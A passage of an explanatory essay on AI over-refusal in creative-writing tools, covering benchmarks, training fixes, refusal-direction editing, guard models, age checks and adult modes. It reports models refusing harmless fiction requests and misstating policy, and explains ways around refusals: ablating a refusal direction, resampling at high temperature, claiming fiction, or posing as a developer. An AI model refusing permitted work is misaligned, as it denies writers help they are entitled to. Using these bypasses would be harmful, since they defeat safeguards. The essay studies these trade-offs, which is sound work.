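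By 2024 XSTest had become too easy. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is a set of 80,000 harder prompts. One language model wrote harmful prompts and rewrote each as five harmless ones, and three other models voted on whether the rewrites were harmless. One rewrite is a question about how to make a realistic prop knife for a play.

At first the rewriting model often only added a story. For example, it turned "How to steal a car" into a request for detailed steps to steal a car in a movie. Cui and colleagues then told it not to use "a fictional or theoretical style". This suited their purpose, since a story doesn't make instructions harmless, but it also removed most of the prompts that resemble a novelist's requests.

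*FalseReject* is harder still. To build it, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had one model write prompts that looked harmful while another tried to judge whether they were. They kept a prompt only if at least one model in a test group refused it, and people then checked the final 1,100 test prompts. Of 29 models, DeepSeek-R1 did best, answering 88%, while GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered fewer than half. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use because the prompts were chosen for causing refusals. The set covers 44 safety topics but isn't sorted by type of writing, so its overall score can't show how a model treats stories.

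These tests can also miss a softened scene. Zhang and colleagues' measure of usefulness counts a cautious partial answer to a harmless prompt as a success. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) contains a better scale, which runs from 1 for a direct answer to 5 for a reply that scolds the user or ends the conversation. A reply that leaves out key details scores 2. If a tool summarised the racist customer's words, its reply would pass a test that checked only for phrases such as "I'm sorry" but could score 2 on this scale.

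AI companies report that their recent models rarely refuse harmless requests. Anthropic described Claude Opus 5's rate of such refusals as among the lowest of any recent model. It also reported "very low rates" for Claude Fable 5 on prompts about the company's usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias.

Outside testers had more trouble with Fable 5. Vals AI found that it refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. In tests by another firm, Artificial Analysis, an older model answered in its place on about 8% of tasks. Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, showed no such substitution in more than 95% of sessions. These results are compatible because most sessions don't involve biology or hacking. But a novelist's session might look as if it does. In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0*,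 Fable 5 blocked four harmless prompts as "cyber content", including two that asked for puzzles and one that asked for game rules.

A researcher could easily start a fiction version of XSTest by pairing "Write the blackmail letter that Clara finds in chapter three" with "Write a blackmail letter to Clara, my old boss". The researcher could then record whether the tool wrote the first letter and, if it did, judge the letter's quality.

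### Training on look-alikes

Training a model to refuse harmful prompts can also make it refuse harmless ones that resemble them, which is called over-refusal. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* using a similarity measure, K. When a model learns to refuse prompt x, its chance of refusing another prompt x′ rises roughly in proportion to K(x′, x), which is high when training on either prompt would change the model in much the same way.

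Suppose training makes the model 10 percentage points more likely to refuse an abusive request. If the novelist's request has a similarity of 0.8 to that one, the model becomes about 8 points more likely to refuse her too. If the similarity is 0.2, the increase is about 2 points.

Lu and colleagues found that ordinary safety training left this similarity high, so they added a stage before it. In that stage, they trained the model to represent 250 harmless prompts from XSTest differently from 500 harmful ones. Ordinary safety training then taught the model to refuse harmful prompts.

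With the extra stage, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, answered 71% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts instead of 34%, while the share of harmful prompts that got a safe reply fell only from 95% to 94%. Llama 3 8B answered 85% of the harmless prompts instead of 59%, and its share of safe replies to harmful prompts fell from 93% to 91%. Separating the two groups first worked better than simply adding harmless XSTest prompts to Qwen's ordinary safety training. When Lu and colleagues tried that, Qwen answered 53% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts.

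But the answers got slightly worse. An AI judge preferred them to the ordinarily trained model's answers only about 46% of the time for both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, where 50% would mean equal quality. Lu and colleagues also counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as an answer, so some of the gain could come from vague replies. The models they tested are much smaller than those behind the best writing tools.

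Zhang and colleagues instead trained models on 12,000 ordinary examples mixed with 1,300 sample answers to look-alike prompts. Llama 3 8B's rate of useful replies rose from 57% to 99% on their own test, but only from 45% to 65% on OR-Bench. The smaller gain on OR-Bench suggests that the model partly learned patterns specific to one dataset. The model became no worse at handling harmful prompts.

The format of the sample answers would also ruin a story. Each one distinguishes the safe and unsafe readings of the question, answers the safe one, warns about the other and ends with a reminder to be careful. This is reasonable for a question about mixing cleaning products, but it would be worse than a refusal in a villain's monologue, because the novelist would have to cut it out every time.

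*Competing Rewards* describes a less rigid method, which rewards a model for answering harmless prompts. The reward is the average of two scores, one for helpfulness and one for not refusing. A developer could add requests for villains' dialogue to those prompts and have novelists judge whether the replies are good.

### Changing refusals inside the model

Editing tools often translate, rephrase or continue text that a writer supplies. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, tested how a small Llama 3.1 model handled such tasks when the text was sensitive. It wrongly refused 18 of 49 translation requests (37%), but only 3 of 186 requests to label each word's part of speech. In one sample prompt, the user asks for a French translation of a question about making chlorine gas at home. The model only has to translate the question, not answer it, and a translator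 working on a war memoir might need that sentence.

Researchers can reduce refusals by editing a model's internal states, the lists of numbers it calculates as it reads. They average these states over harmful prompts that the model refused and over harmless prompts that it answered, then subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, r, associated with refusing. They scale r to length 1 and replace each internal state h with h − (h·r)r, which removes the part of h that lies along r.

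Applied to every request, this edit cut wrongful refusals from 55% to 25%, but it also cut correct refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 20%. Maskey and colleagues explain that correct refusals share one direction across tasks, while wrongful refusals differ from task to task. An edit fitted to each task did better. It eliminated wrongful refusals in the test, but still cut correct refusals by more than half, to 30%.

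In an editing tool, the task is often clear because the user has clicked "translate", so the tool could apply the edit only to translation requests. However, a company that rents its model from OpenAI or Anthropic usually can't reach its internal states, so only the model's developer could make the change. The benefit may also be smaller in models other than Llama. In Llama, a single direction described correct refusals better than wrongful ones by 33 percentage points, but the difference was only 4 points in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and 6 in Google's Gemma 3.

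For fiction, the main difficulty is how Maskey and colleagues decided which refusals were wrong. They treated rephrasing as potentially harmful, giving the example of a request for a more persuasive version of a call to bomb civilian infrastructure. Refusing is sensible if the user plans to publish the result as a real speech, but a novelist who wants a warlord to sound less wooden would make the same request. They also counted 56 refusals to continue a passage as correct and 11 as wrong, because a continuation can repeat what was harmful in the original. A tool could therefore meet this standard by translating a villain's finished dialogue while refusing to help write it.

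### Judging the reply instead of the request

OpenAI's safe completions avoid some guessing about users' motives. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how unreliable that guessing was. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered a technical question about igniting fireworks at a distance, then refused a blunter request for the same information.

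In the new method, each training reply gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is h × s, so a dangerous reply gets no reward however helpful it is. A reply that explains a refusal well or suggests an alternative can get some credit for helpfulness.

In a crime novel, an extortionist might put a wired lunchbox on a café counter and ask the owner which school her daughter attends. The scene needs the owner's fear and the extortionist's good manners, but it doesn't need to describe a working circuit. The table gives invented scores for this scene and for the scene of racist abuse.

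| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion scene with working bomb instructions | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Extortion scene without them | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Refusal with suggestions | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Racist abuse, with the customer's words quoted | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Racist abuse, with the words summarised | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The reward favours the reply a good novelist would want for the extortionist, but it favours the softened scene for the racist customer because the policy in this example treats quoted slurs as a partial violation. If the policy gave the quoted version a safety score above 0.6, the reward would favour that version instead. The method only makes the model better at following the policy, so whether the novelist gets the quoted version depends on how the policy scores slurs in fiction.

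Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, covering crime, sex, hate and private information. They also trained two otherwise matching models, one to refuse and one to use safe completions, and asked people to compare their replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. The reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied.

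Automated grading of the matched pair found a small drop in safety on openly malicious requests about crime, though the extra failures were probably less serious. Yuan and colleagues report no separate results for fiction. The gain in helpfulness on clearly harmless prompts was also small, so novelists whose requests already look harmless may notice little change.

A user's stated intent still matters under the new policy. If someone says, "I want to blow up this building", the model should decline to give even general information. But a novelist might paste that line in as dialogue, so the model has to recognise when a character is speaking.

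*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more modest change, which keeps the refusal but steers the model towards explaining it and offering a constructive alternative. This might satisfy the writer in Qin and colleagues' study who wanted a reasonable explanation for refusals, though she still wouldn't get the scene.

### Guard models that read a policy

An ordinary classifier learns a rule from labelled examples, so changing the rule usually means collecting new labels and retraining. OpenAI's guard model gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes a policy written by the developer as input and reasons about whether a text breaks it. The developer can change the policy without retraining the model.

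A developer could write, "Allow slurs in dialogue when the surrounding story shows who is speaking and to whom. Block abuse addressed to a real, identifiable person." The guard model could then pass the novelist's scene and stop an abusive letter to a neighbour. The developer could also publish the policy, which would help meet the legality test that Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues adapted from human rights law.

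But a model can apply a sensible policy badly. ShieldGemma, the guard model in Chance and Chang's audit, became more lenient towards both reclaimed and derogatory slurs when its prompt explained the difference. Newer models reason much better, but a developer would still need to test them on pairs of scenes, one acceptable and one not. The guard model also needs enough of the chapter to identify who is speaking.

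Figures in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) suggest how much an extra guard model can block. The paper tested two, LlamaGuard-4 and Shieldstral, on JailbreakBench, which pairs harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes. Its percentages imply that Qwen2.5 answered 96 of the 200 prompts, and that only about nine of those 96 were harmful. Shieldstral flagged 49 of the 96, so at least 40 of its flags were on harmless prompts. LlamaGuard-4 flagged 13. Neither result shows how a guard model that reasons from a policy would perform, but one that flags too many harmless prompts could undo the gains from training the writing model not to over-refuse.

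Checking also slows replies. LlamaGuard-4 added 5% to 19% to the typical wait, and a guard model that reasons at length about each page would presumably add more. A writing tool could run a quick classifier first and send only the doubtful pages to the slower model.

### Refusals and livelier prose

Writers who find a tool's prose dull can sometimes raise its temperature, which makes the model choose words more randomly. The model raises each word's probability to the power of 1/T, where T is the temperature, then rescales the results to total 100%. Suppose a reply has a 90% chance of opening with "Sorry" and a 10% chance of opening with "Sure". At a temperature of 2, these become 75% and 25%. Raising the temperature to get less predictable metaphors therefore also makes the model less likely to refuse.

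Howard and colleagues measured this in seven models. At a temperature of 2, the models repeated an average of 91.9% of the refusals they gave with no randomness. When the researchers tried each refused prompt ten times, between 15% and 38% of those prompts got at least one coherent answer, depending on the model. Someone who wants harmful text can therefore sometimes get it by retrying a refused prompt.

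The remedy is to have the model begin its reply with no randomness. If the opening matches a known refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I", the model finishes the refusal and the tool shows it to the user. Otherwise, the tool discards the opening and generates the reply at the higher temperature. This preserved 98.3% of refusals and added only 2% to 4% to the typical wait. At least 98.1% of the prompts that the model would have answered still got the higher temperature.

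The method also preserves mistaken refusals, as Howard and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a tool refuses 1,000 requests and 95% of the refusals are mistakes, as in the first section's middle example. At a temperature of 2, the method would keep about 64 refusals that would otherwise have disappeared. If it kept mistaken and correct refusals at the same rate, about 61 of the 64 would be mistakes. A developer should reduce over-refusal before using the method, or the novelist will lose even the chance of getting her scene on the second try.

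### What each method gains and loses

The table compares the methods that have usable figures. In each pair, the first figure is without the method and the second is with it.

| Method and source | Harmless requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Sample answers, Llama 3 8B (Zhang and colleagues) | 45% → 65% got a useful reply | 95% → 96% handled safely |
| Separating look-alikes, Qwen2.5-7B (Lu and colleagues) | 34% → 71% answered | 95% → 94% handled safely |
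| Separating look-alikes, Llama 3 8B (Lu and colleagues) | 59% → 85% answered | 93% → 91% handled safely |
| One internal edit for all tasks (Maskey and colleagues) | 45% → 75% answered | 65% → 20% refused |
| Internal edit for each task (Maskey and colleagues) | 45% → 100% answered | 65% → 30% refused |
| Safe completions (Yuan and colleagues) | Small gain in helpfulness | About as safe overall |
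| Preserving refusals at high temperature (Howard and colleagues) | No gain | 92% → 98% of all refusals kept, including mistakes |

The rows come from different tests, so a higher figure in one row doesn't mean its method is better. Comparing each method's gains with its losses is more informative. Suppose a tool receives 10,000 harmless requests that resemble abuse and 1,000 abusive ones. At the published rates, separating look-alikes in Qwen would allow 3,700 more harmless requests and 10 more abusive ones, a ratio of 370 to 1. For Llama, the ratio would be 130 to 1. The task-by-task internal edit would allow 5,500 more harmless requests but 350 more abusive ones, or about 16 to 1.

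The figure of 370 is uncertain because it depends on a one-point change in safety, which could be due to rounding or chance, but the gap between 16 and 130 is large enough to matter. A developer who can train the model would do better to separate the look-alikes during training than to remove refusals afterwards. Safe completions could then handle scenes that need menace but not instructions. None of these methods can distinguish identical requests made for different purposes unless the tool has information beyond the text.

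### What the writer tells the tool

Writers can supply some of that information. The *GenAI4IDN* testers got past some refusals by stating that the content was fictional. Other refusals had nothing to do with safety. One model wouldn't explain a game character's childhood fear of bananas because the explanation would have been made up. The testers solved this by telling such models to act as a narrative designer inventing the material.

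A user's claim to be writing a book is useful evidence only if honest users make it more often than dishonest ones. Suppose a certain kind of request is as likely to be abusive as harmless, and 60% of novelists mention their book, while 20% of abusers falsely mention one. A request that mentions a book is then three times as likely to be harmless as abusive. Once people learn that mentioning a book makes the tool more permissive, perhaps 95% of both groups will do it, and the filter will no longer be able to use the claim to distinguish them.

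Asking for a manuscript as proof would help less than it once did. An abuser could upload someone else's novel or have a writing tool produce one in minutes. The requirement would hurt honest beginners most, because someone just starting a first book has nothing to upload.

Information about the story is more useful than information about its author. The novelist could attach a note saying that the shopkeeper narrates the book and quotes customers as he heard them. A guard model could compare the note with the page without needing the novelist's race, history or publication record. Stating her race might not help anyway, since Haq and Saldías found that one model was less likely to complete a task when the user was introduced as a Black man.

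Someone could still write a false note, get the scene and copy out the insults. How much this matters depends on what he gains. He gains little from the insults, because he could have written them himself in a minute. Working bomb instructions could do enormous harm, so a tool should ignore the note when deciding whether to include them.

Notes about the author reveal more private information. A survivor might get her chapter through by explaining that the abuse happened to her, but she would have to tell a company something she may not have told her family. The AI Dungeon players who left when moderators began reading their stories would probably object to a filter that analyzed months of their conversations, even if it made fewer mistakes. A tool could use only a note about the current project, show the writer what it had stored, and delete it at her request. It would sometimes block a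 scene that a fuller history would have cleared, but some writers would gladly accept that.

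## Different limits for different writers

A writer's note helps a tool apply its rule to one story. Other proposals would change the rule itself, so that the same request could get different replies depending on whether it came from a 40-year-old novelist or a 14-year-old student, or through a horror app or a homework app. All of these proposals are open to the objections that people who intend abuse will choose the loosest setting and that members of a community disagree about what to allow.

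### Rules that a setting can change

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* presented a first draft of the company's rules in May 2024. That draft grouped erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unrequested profanity as content unsuitable for work. Many users and developers then asked for a "grown-up mode". The February 2025 edition added a commitment to intellectual freedom, under which OpenAI wanted people to be able to create "without arbitrary restrictions".

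By October 2025, OpenAI's rule on erotica was more flexible than its rule on slurs. OpenAI (2025) placed the rule on erotica and gore at the "system" level, so it can vary the rule by product or by the user's age. It placed the rule on hateful content, including slurs, at the "root" level, which no setting can change. OpenAI was still exploring a grown-up mode, which would apply only to erotica and gore. Such a mode could have let a romance novelist include a love scene, but it would not have helped a novelist write a character, such as a customer, who shouts racist abuse.

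The rule on erotica also covers depictions of rape, so an adult setting might help a survivor describe an assault she suffered at 30. A stricter rule applies if she was 12. Sexual content involving minors is the one category OpenAI prohibits in every circumstance, "whether fictional or real", and the model is not allowed even to translate or correct such text. The rule allows non-graphic references to abuse in personal accounts, provided the model keeps "a factual tone". A memoirist could therefore get help saying what happened to her, but perhaps not in the angry or bewildered voice she wants.

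The 29 October 2026 edition probably changed little of this. Mowshowitz judged it "philosophically and practically similar" to its predecessor, with the same red lines. The review focuses on what looks new and important, and none of its headings mention fiction, sex or slurs.

Two of the changes it describes could still affect writers. The model should now make more use of a user's history without overgeneralising from it, which might help a novelist who has spent months on the same plot. The new text also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A model makes this mistake if it has the racist customer apologise on the assumption that the novelist would prefer that on reflection.

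Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 relies more on judgment. It firmly bans child sexual abuse material, but a realistic portrayal of a crime calls for weighing the value of the creative work against the possible misuse of the information. It also suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message, then choosing the reply that would be best across the whole group. A model should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million is dangerous, and grant others even if most senders have bad intentions, because the harm would be small.

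This reasoning suits the novelist better than OpenAI's rule on slurs does. She needs the page of racist abuse, and a man with a grudge could do almost as much harm without it.

The drawback is that she can't predict what the model will decide. Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character, and thinks the gap between them has widened. By the legality test that Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues use, a rule she can read before starting her book is better than a judgment she discovers partway through writing it, even if the judgment allows more.

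### The adult mode

In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults, in line with OpenAI's principle to "treat adult users like adults". When critics objected, he called erotica "just one example of us allowing more user freedom for adults", according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI planned to launch the mode that December, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026. It reportedly wouldn't have produced pornographic images, audio or video, so it would mainly have benefited people who wanted text.

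OpenAI shelved its plan for an erotic ChatGPT in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, gives several reasons: the company's advisers had already opposed the plan, some employees doubted that it fitted OpenAI's mission, and some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside".

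Engineers also found it hard to make OpenAI's models write sexual content reliably, since the company had trained them to avoid it. When they used training data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out. Developers therefore have to do more than switch off a classifier to build an adult mode. They have to train a model to write sex scenes between adults without producing the other material, and to keep avoiding sexual content for users outside that mode.

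These objections don't all apply equally to novelists. The advisers worried about dependence among users who grow attached to a chatbot, and a romance writer drafting a chapter is usually not in that position. OpenAI could have tried a narrower version first, allowing explicit scenes in a document editor but not in conversation with a chatbot that plays the user's lover. Some users would still have turned the document into role-play, as players did with AI Dungeon. The investors would have objected to any version, because their concern was OpenAI's name appearing next to the word "erotica".

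OpenAI said it would wait for long-term research into the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment. ChatGPT's adult content mode still had no launch date in September 2026, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica.

Adult users had meanwhile complained that the existing rules were stricter in practice than on paper. The title of one thread on OpenAI's forum begins *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*. The user who started it asked ChatGPT about the planned change, and the chatbot answered that explicit content would never be allowed, though it had no way of knowing that.

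### When the age check is wrong

The adult mode depended on software that estimates a user's age. At one point it misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The Next Web instead gives the share of all users who might be misclassified, about 10%. OpenAI replied that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof.

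About 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. At a 12% error rate, the age check would have treated about 12 million of them as adults and given them access to erotica, though many would never have asked for it.

The opposite mistake, treating an adult as a minor, got less attention. If ChatGPT had 700 million adult users a week and the age check misjudged 5% of them (both figures are invented), it would treat 35 million adults as minors.

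| Actual age | Treated as adults | Treated as minors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million minors | 12 million | 88 million |
| 700 million adults | 665 million | 35 million |

Minors would make up less than 2% of the people treated as adults, while adults would make up 28% of those treated as minors. Because there are more adults than minors, an age check that treats millions of children as adults can still put far more adults under children's rules.

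OpenAI's policy makes adults more likely to be treated as minors. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) explains that OpenAI applies the under-18 version when it isn't confident about someone's age. Suppose a service has 100 million minors and 700 million adults, and greater caution cuts the share of minors taken for adults from 12% to 3% but raises the share of adults taken for minors from 5% to 15%. This would protect 9 million more minors and misclassify 70 million more adults, or about eight adults for each minor. Supporters of firm blocking could reasonably accept that trade-off, since the adults can get the restrictions lifted and the children may not know they need protecting.

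Adults can avoid the limits meant for teenagers by proving their age. Altman (2025) wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that OpenAI might ask for identity documents in some cases or countries, and called this "a privacy compromise for adults" that was worth making. For many people it would take two minutes, but a survivor of abuse who hasn't told her family would be linking her legal name to the account that holds her memoir, and she might prefer to leave the chapter about it unwritten.

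The mistakes may also affect some writers more than others. OpenAI's system estimates age from how people use ChatGPT. A 50-year-old woman who writes novels for teenagers might often ask about exams, school discos and how a 15-year-old would text a boy she likes. The system could plausibly classify her as a teenager, and she would find out when ChatGPT refused to help with the chapter where the girl's brother dies. OpenAI could check for this by measuring the error rate separately for adults who write a lot of fiction.

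### Suicide in a teenager's story

Altman's post also set different rules for adults and teenagers who want to write stories about suicide. By default, ChatGPT shouldn't explain how to commit suicide, but if an adult wants help with a story that depicts one, "the model should help with that request". It shouldn't discuss suicide or self-harm with a teenager, "even in a creative writing setting". The post appeared in September 2025, weeks after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over their son's death.

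An article carried by the digital newsstand Magzter discussed the exception for adults and was skeptical of Altman's promise of age restrictions, comparing them to earlier efforts to keep young people off social media. If 12% of minors passed as adults, the exception would reach some of the people it was meant to exclude. But the danger depends on what "help" includes, and a tool that always leaves out the method avoids that particular harm whatever the reader's age.

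The rule for teenagers also has a drawback. A 16-year-old whose friend has killed himself may want to write a poem about the funeral, and a tool that won't discuss suicide can't help her. OpenAI's principles for under-18s, published in December 2025, are a little more flexible. Under them, the model should "take extra care" with suicide, graphic content and romantic role-play, offer safer alternatives and encourage the teenager to talk to someone offline. With teenagers, it should be "neither condescending to them nor treating them as adults". Altman's sentence, read literally, rules out helping with the poem, but a model following OpenAI's principles could help and ask the girl how she is.

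ChatGPT for Teens, a stricter version of the chatbot, began to roll out on 18 August 2026. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* that OpenAI would try to enrol all young users automatically. In *ChatGPT for Teens Is an Immediate, Dismal Failure*, Tangermann (2026) thought, based on early impressions, that the new version was unlikely to improve matters much.

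In October the campaign group Common Sense Media published the results of more extensive testing of ChatGPT for Teens. The chatbot failed in five key areas, and the group called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Some of the promised guardrails didn't work, according to *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

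This makes it harder for OpenAI to justify relaxing the rules for adults by giving teenagers a separate mode. If the teenage version can't be relied on, attorneys general and parents have good reason to want the adult version strict as well, because some children will always end up using it. A fair test of the teenage mode would also include harmless poems and stories by teenagers, since the mode could easily refuse the poem about the funeral and still answer a dangerous question phrased in a way its makers hadn't expected.

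### Who chooses the loosest setting

Besides dividing writers by age, a tool could let every writer choose between a strict setting and a loose one. The obvious objection is that abusers will choose the loose one.

If writers can choose a looser filter, people who intend abuse will probably choose it too. Suppose a tool has 1,000,000 users, of whom 1,000 intend abuse. One in ten harmless users chooses the loose setting because they write horror or memoir, and 95% of the abusers choose it too. The loose setting then has 99,900 harmless users and 950 abusers. Abusers make up 0.94% of that group, about nine times their 0.1% share of all users, but 99% of the group is still harmless.

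Only 50 abusers remain among the nearly 900,000 people on the strict setting, or about one in 18,000. At that rate, almost everything the strict filter blocks would be harmless. It would no longer defend against abusers, but it would serve people who prefer not to come across certain material. Serving them is a good reason to keep it. A gay teenager who asks for a school story shouldn't get a page of slurs, whether or not anyone meant harm.

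So a setting works well for text that mainly risks upsetting the reader, who has chosen the setting, but badly for text that harms somebody else. If a loose setting released working bomb instructions, 950 people would know where to find them. Harassment falls in between, because the man with the grudge can get his page of abuse from the loose setting but gains only a little convenience.

The calculation also suggests that a company's reviewers would find far more abuse per hour by sampling flagged text from the loose setting than by sampling it from every setting. But they would also be reading the drafts of the horror writers and memoirists who had chosen the loose setting, and those writers might switch back to the strict one to avoid being watched.

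### Settings for each product

Companies that build writing tools on another company's model can already set some limits. In OpenAI's chain of command, a developer's instructions outrank the user's, and OpenAI says it aims to give developers "broad latitude". A comedy app could tell the model to be rude. Under the October 2025 rules, even a user can ask to be mocked for being short and balding, because the rule against gratuitous abuse is only a default.

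But a developer can't override anything at the system or root level. An app for romance novelists can't unlock erotica unless OpenAI changes the setting for that app, and no app can unlock hateful content. Anthropic similarly lets developers adjust Claude's defaults within limits it sets, and lets users make smaller changes, such as asking for cruder language.

Developers can also add limits. OpenAI has published teen-safety policies for use with gpt-oss-safeguard, its guard model that applies a written policy. The developer of a homework app could adopt these policies unchanged, and the developer of a horror app that admits only verified adults could write different ones.

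One research method would build this flexibility into the writing model. In *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024), Jingyu Zhang and colleagues trained models to follow a "safety config", a plain-language description of what a particular product allows. The model reads this description in its instructions before each conversation, so a company can change the limits by editing the description, without retraining the model.

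The researchers score each reply by multiplying its helpfulness, from 0 to 1, by +1 if it follows the config or −1 if it breaks it. If the config for the novelist's tool allows slurs in dialogue, a full version of her scene, with a helpfulness of 1, scores +1. The same scene scores −1 under a homework app's config, which forbids them. A bare refusal scores 0 under both because it has no helpfulness. This scoring rewards the model for writing the scene where the product permits it and refusing where it doesn't. In OpenAI's safe completions, by contrast, there is only one policy, and a reply that breaks it scores 0 however helpful it is.

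Product settings only partly answer the objection about abusers. OpenAI's own document points out that, on its API, a model can't detect whether the user is someone other than the developer. Anyone can open a developer account, claim to run a fiction app for adults and then use the model themselves. This takes more effort and carries more risk than typing "this is for a novel", because a developer account usually has a payment card attached and the company can close it. That may deter a curious 13-year-old, but it won't deter someone determined.

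They do even less about disagreement within a community, because whoever writes the config decides for everyone who uses the product. If a press for Black writers sets up a shared tool, one person has to decide whether it allows the n-word in dialogue.

### Choosing the jury

Jury learning is a way to make that decision when people disagree. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced it in *Jury Learning* (2022). An ordinary classifier learns one label for each text, usually the majority's. Theirs learns to predict how each annotator would judge a text. The operator then specifies the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men. The system fills the seats with matching annotators, predicts their votes and returns the jury's verdict.

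Suppose 60% of the gay annotators would call the line affectionate when the host greets two gay friends with a slur, compared with 30% of general readers. If the system draws a random jury of 11 from each group and each jury decides by majority, the results are as follows.

| Jury | Average votes for "affectionate" | Juries that would allow the line |
|---|---|---|
| 11 general readers | 3.3 | 8% |
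| 6 gay readers and 5 general readers | 5.1 | 40% |
| 11 gay readers | 6.6 | 75% |

The same line's chances can be 8% or 75%, depending on who sits on the jury. A developer makes the same choice when hiring annotators for an ordinary classifier, but nobody outside the company sees it. When Gordon and colleagues had practitioners choose juries for online comments, the practitioners' choices changed 14% of the classifier's decisions.

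Even the all-gay jury would block the line one time in four, because the group is split. Drawing hundreds of juries and taking the most common verdict would remove the effect of chance, but it would also reduce a 60–40 split to "allowed" and hide the 40% who disagreed. A writing tool could instead tell the writer that about four in ten gay readers would probably find the greeting hateful, and let him decide whether he wants that reaction. Many novelists would find this more useful than having the line simply blocked or allowed.

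Jury learning requires each annotator's judgments to be predictable, and for reclaimed slurs they may not be. Chance and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other at best slightly more often than if they had been guessing at random. Jury learning is well suited to the problem if each annotator consistently applies a different standard, but not if their answers change from day to day. Researchers could find out which is the case by having the same people label the same posts a month apart.

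It also matters who picks the jurors. If the writer does, a man who wants to harass his neighbour can choose 11 people who find nothing offensive. A platform could prevent this by requiring that members of the targeted group fill most of the seats, but it would then have to decide who counts as a member. The trans participant who felt that the f-word belonged to cisgender gay men shows how difficult that is. The platform would have to decide whether the group means gay men or all LGBTQ+ people, and whether to seat younger or older members, using a set of categories that will leave some people out.

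The choice is easier for a single writer, because she needs to consider only the readers she is writing for. A Black novelist could choose older Black readers from the region where her grandfather grew up. The data would probably include only a handful of such annotators, so the system would have to estimate the group's views from those few people, and it should make that clear to her.

### Leaving for another tool

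A writer who can't change a tool's limits can switch to another tool. Some of AI Dungeon's players went to NovelAI, and at least one frustrated ChatGPT user already had a copy of the novel in Sudowrite. The Next Web notes that a group of "smaller, less scrutinised companies" already serves the market for AI erotica, which is partly why OpenAI's investors saw little to gain from entering it.

Open-weight models go further. Their developers publish the trained model itself, so anyone with a powerful enough computer can run it at home. No outside classifier checks the drafts, no stranger reads them, and there is no account to suspend. The model's training still affects what it writes, so a novelist may find her villain oddly polite. She, or someone with more technical skill, can train the model further on other fiction or apply the internal edit that Maskey and colleagues tested, which removes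 good refusals along with bad ones.

Leaving mainstream tools for a self-installed language model is the clearest case of abusers choosing the loosest setting, because no company can take that setting away. Strict filters in mainstream tools can still protect people who act on impulse, even if they do nothing about people who plan. A teenager in a bad state at two in the morning will use whatever is already on his phone, and he is unlikely to install a language model first. Supporters of latitude sometimes conclude that strict mainstream filters are pointless, but that overlooks this protection.

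Switching to another tool after a refusal mostly helps writers with money, time and confidence. A novelist who switches has to pay for a second subscription or a better computer, and learn to use it. A survivor who was already unsure about writing her memoir may take the first refusal as a sign that she shouldn't.

Tuning an open model deals well with disagreement inside a community. If a group of queer writers tunes one on its own fiction and then quarrels over the f-slur, the dissenters can copy the model and change it, so the group doesn't have to agree on one rule. But small groups can rarely afford to maintain one model, let alone two, and a writer who wants to publish for the general public will still have to deal with readers on both sides.

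### Tags and warnings

Archive of Our Own, the fan-fiction library, mostly labels difficult stories instead of blocking them. Authors give each work a rating, from general audiences to explicit. They also either say whether it contains graphic violence, the death of a major character, rape or sex involving someone under 18, or state that they have chosen not to warn. They can add their own tags too, and volunteers link tags that mean the same thing so that searches work. Readers use the tags to find stories or avoid them.

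In a writing tool, the classifier that now blocks the novelist's scene could instead label it, for example as "racist slurs in dialogue", and she would click to see the text. She could also tick a box once to allow such text throughout the book. The gay teenager with the school story would leave the box empty, and the tool would keep slurs out or hide them.

This greatly reduces the time writers lose to a classifier's mistakes. At the middle threshold in the first section's example, the filter blocked 19,980 harmless requests. If writers spent ten minutes rewording each one, they would lose 3,330 hours in total, compared with about 28 hours if each took only a five-second click.

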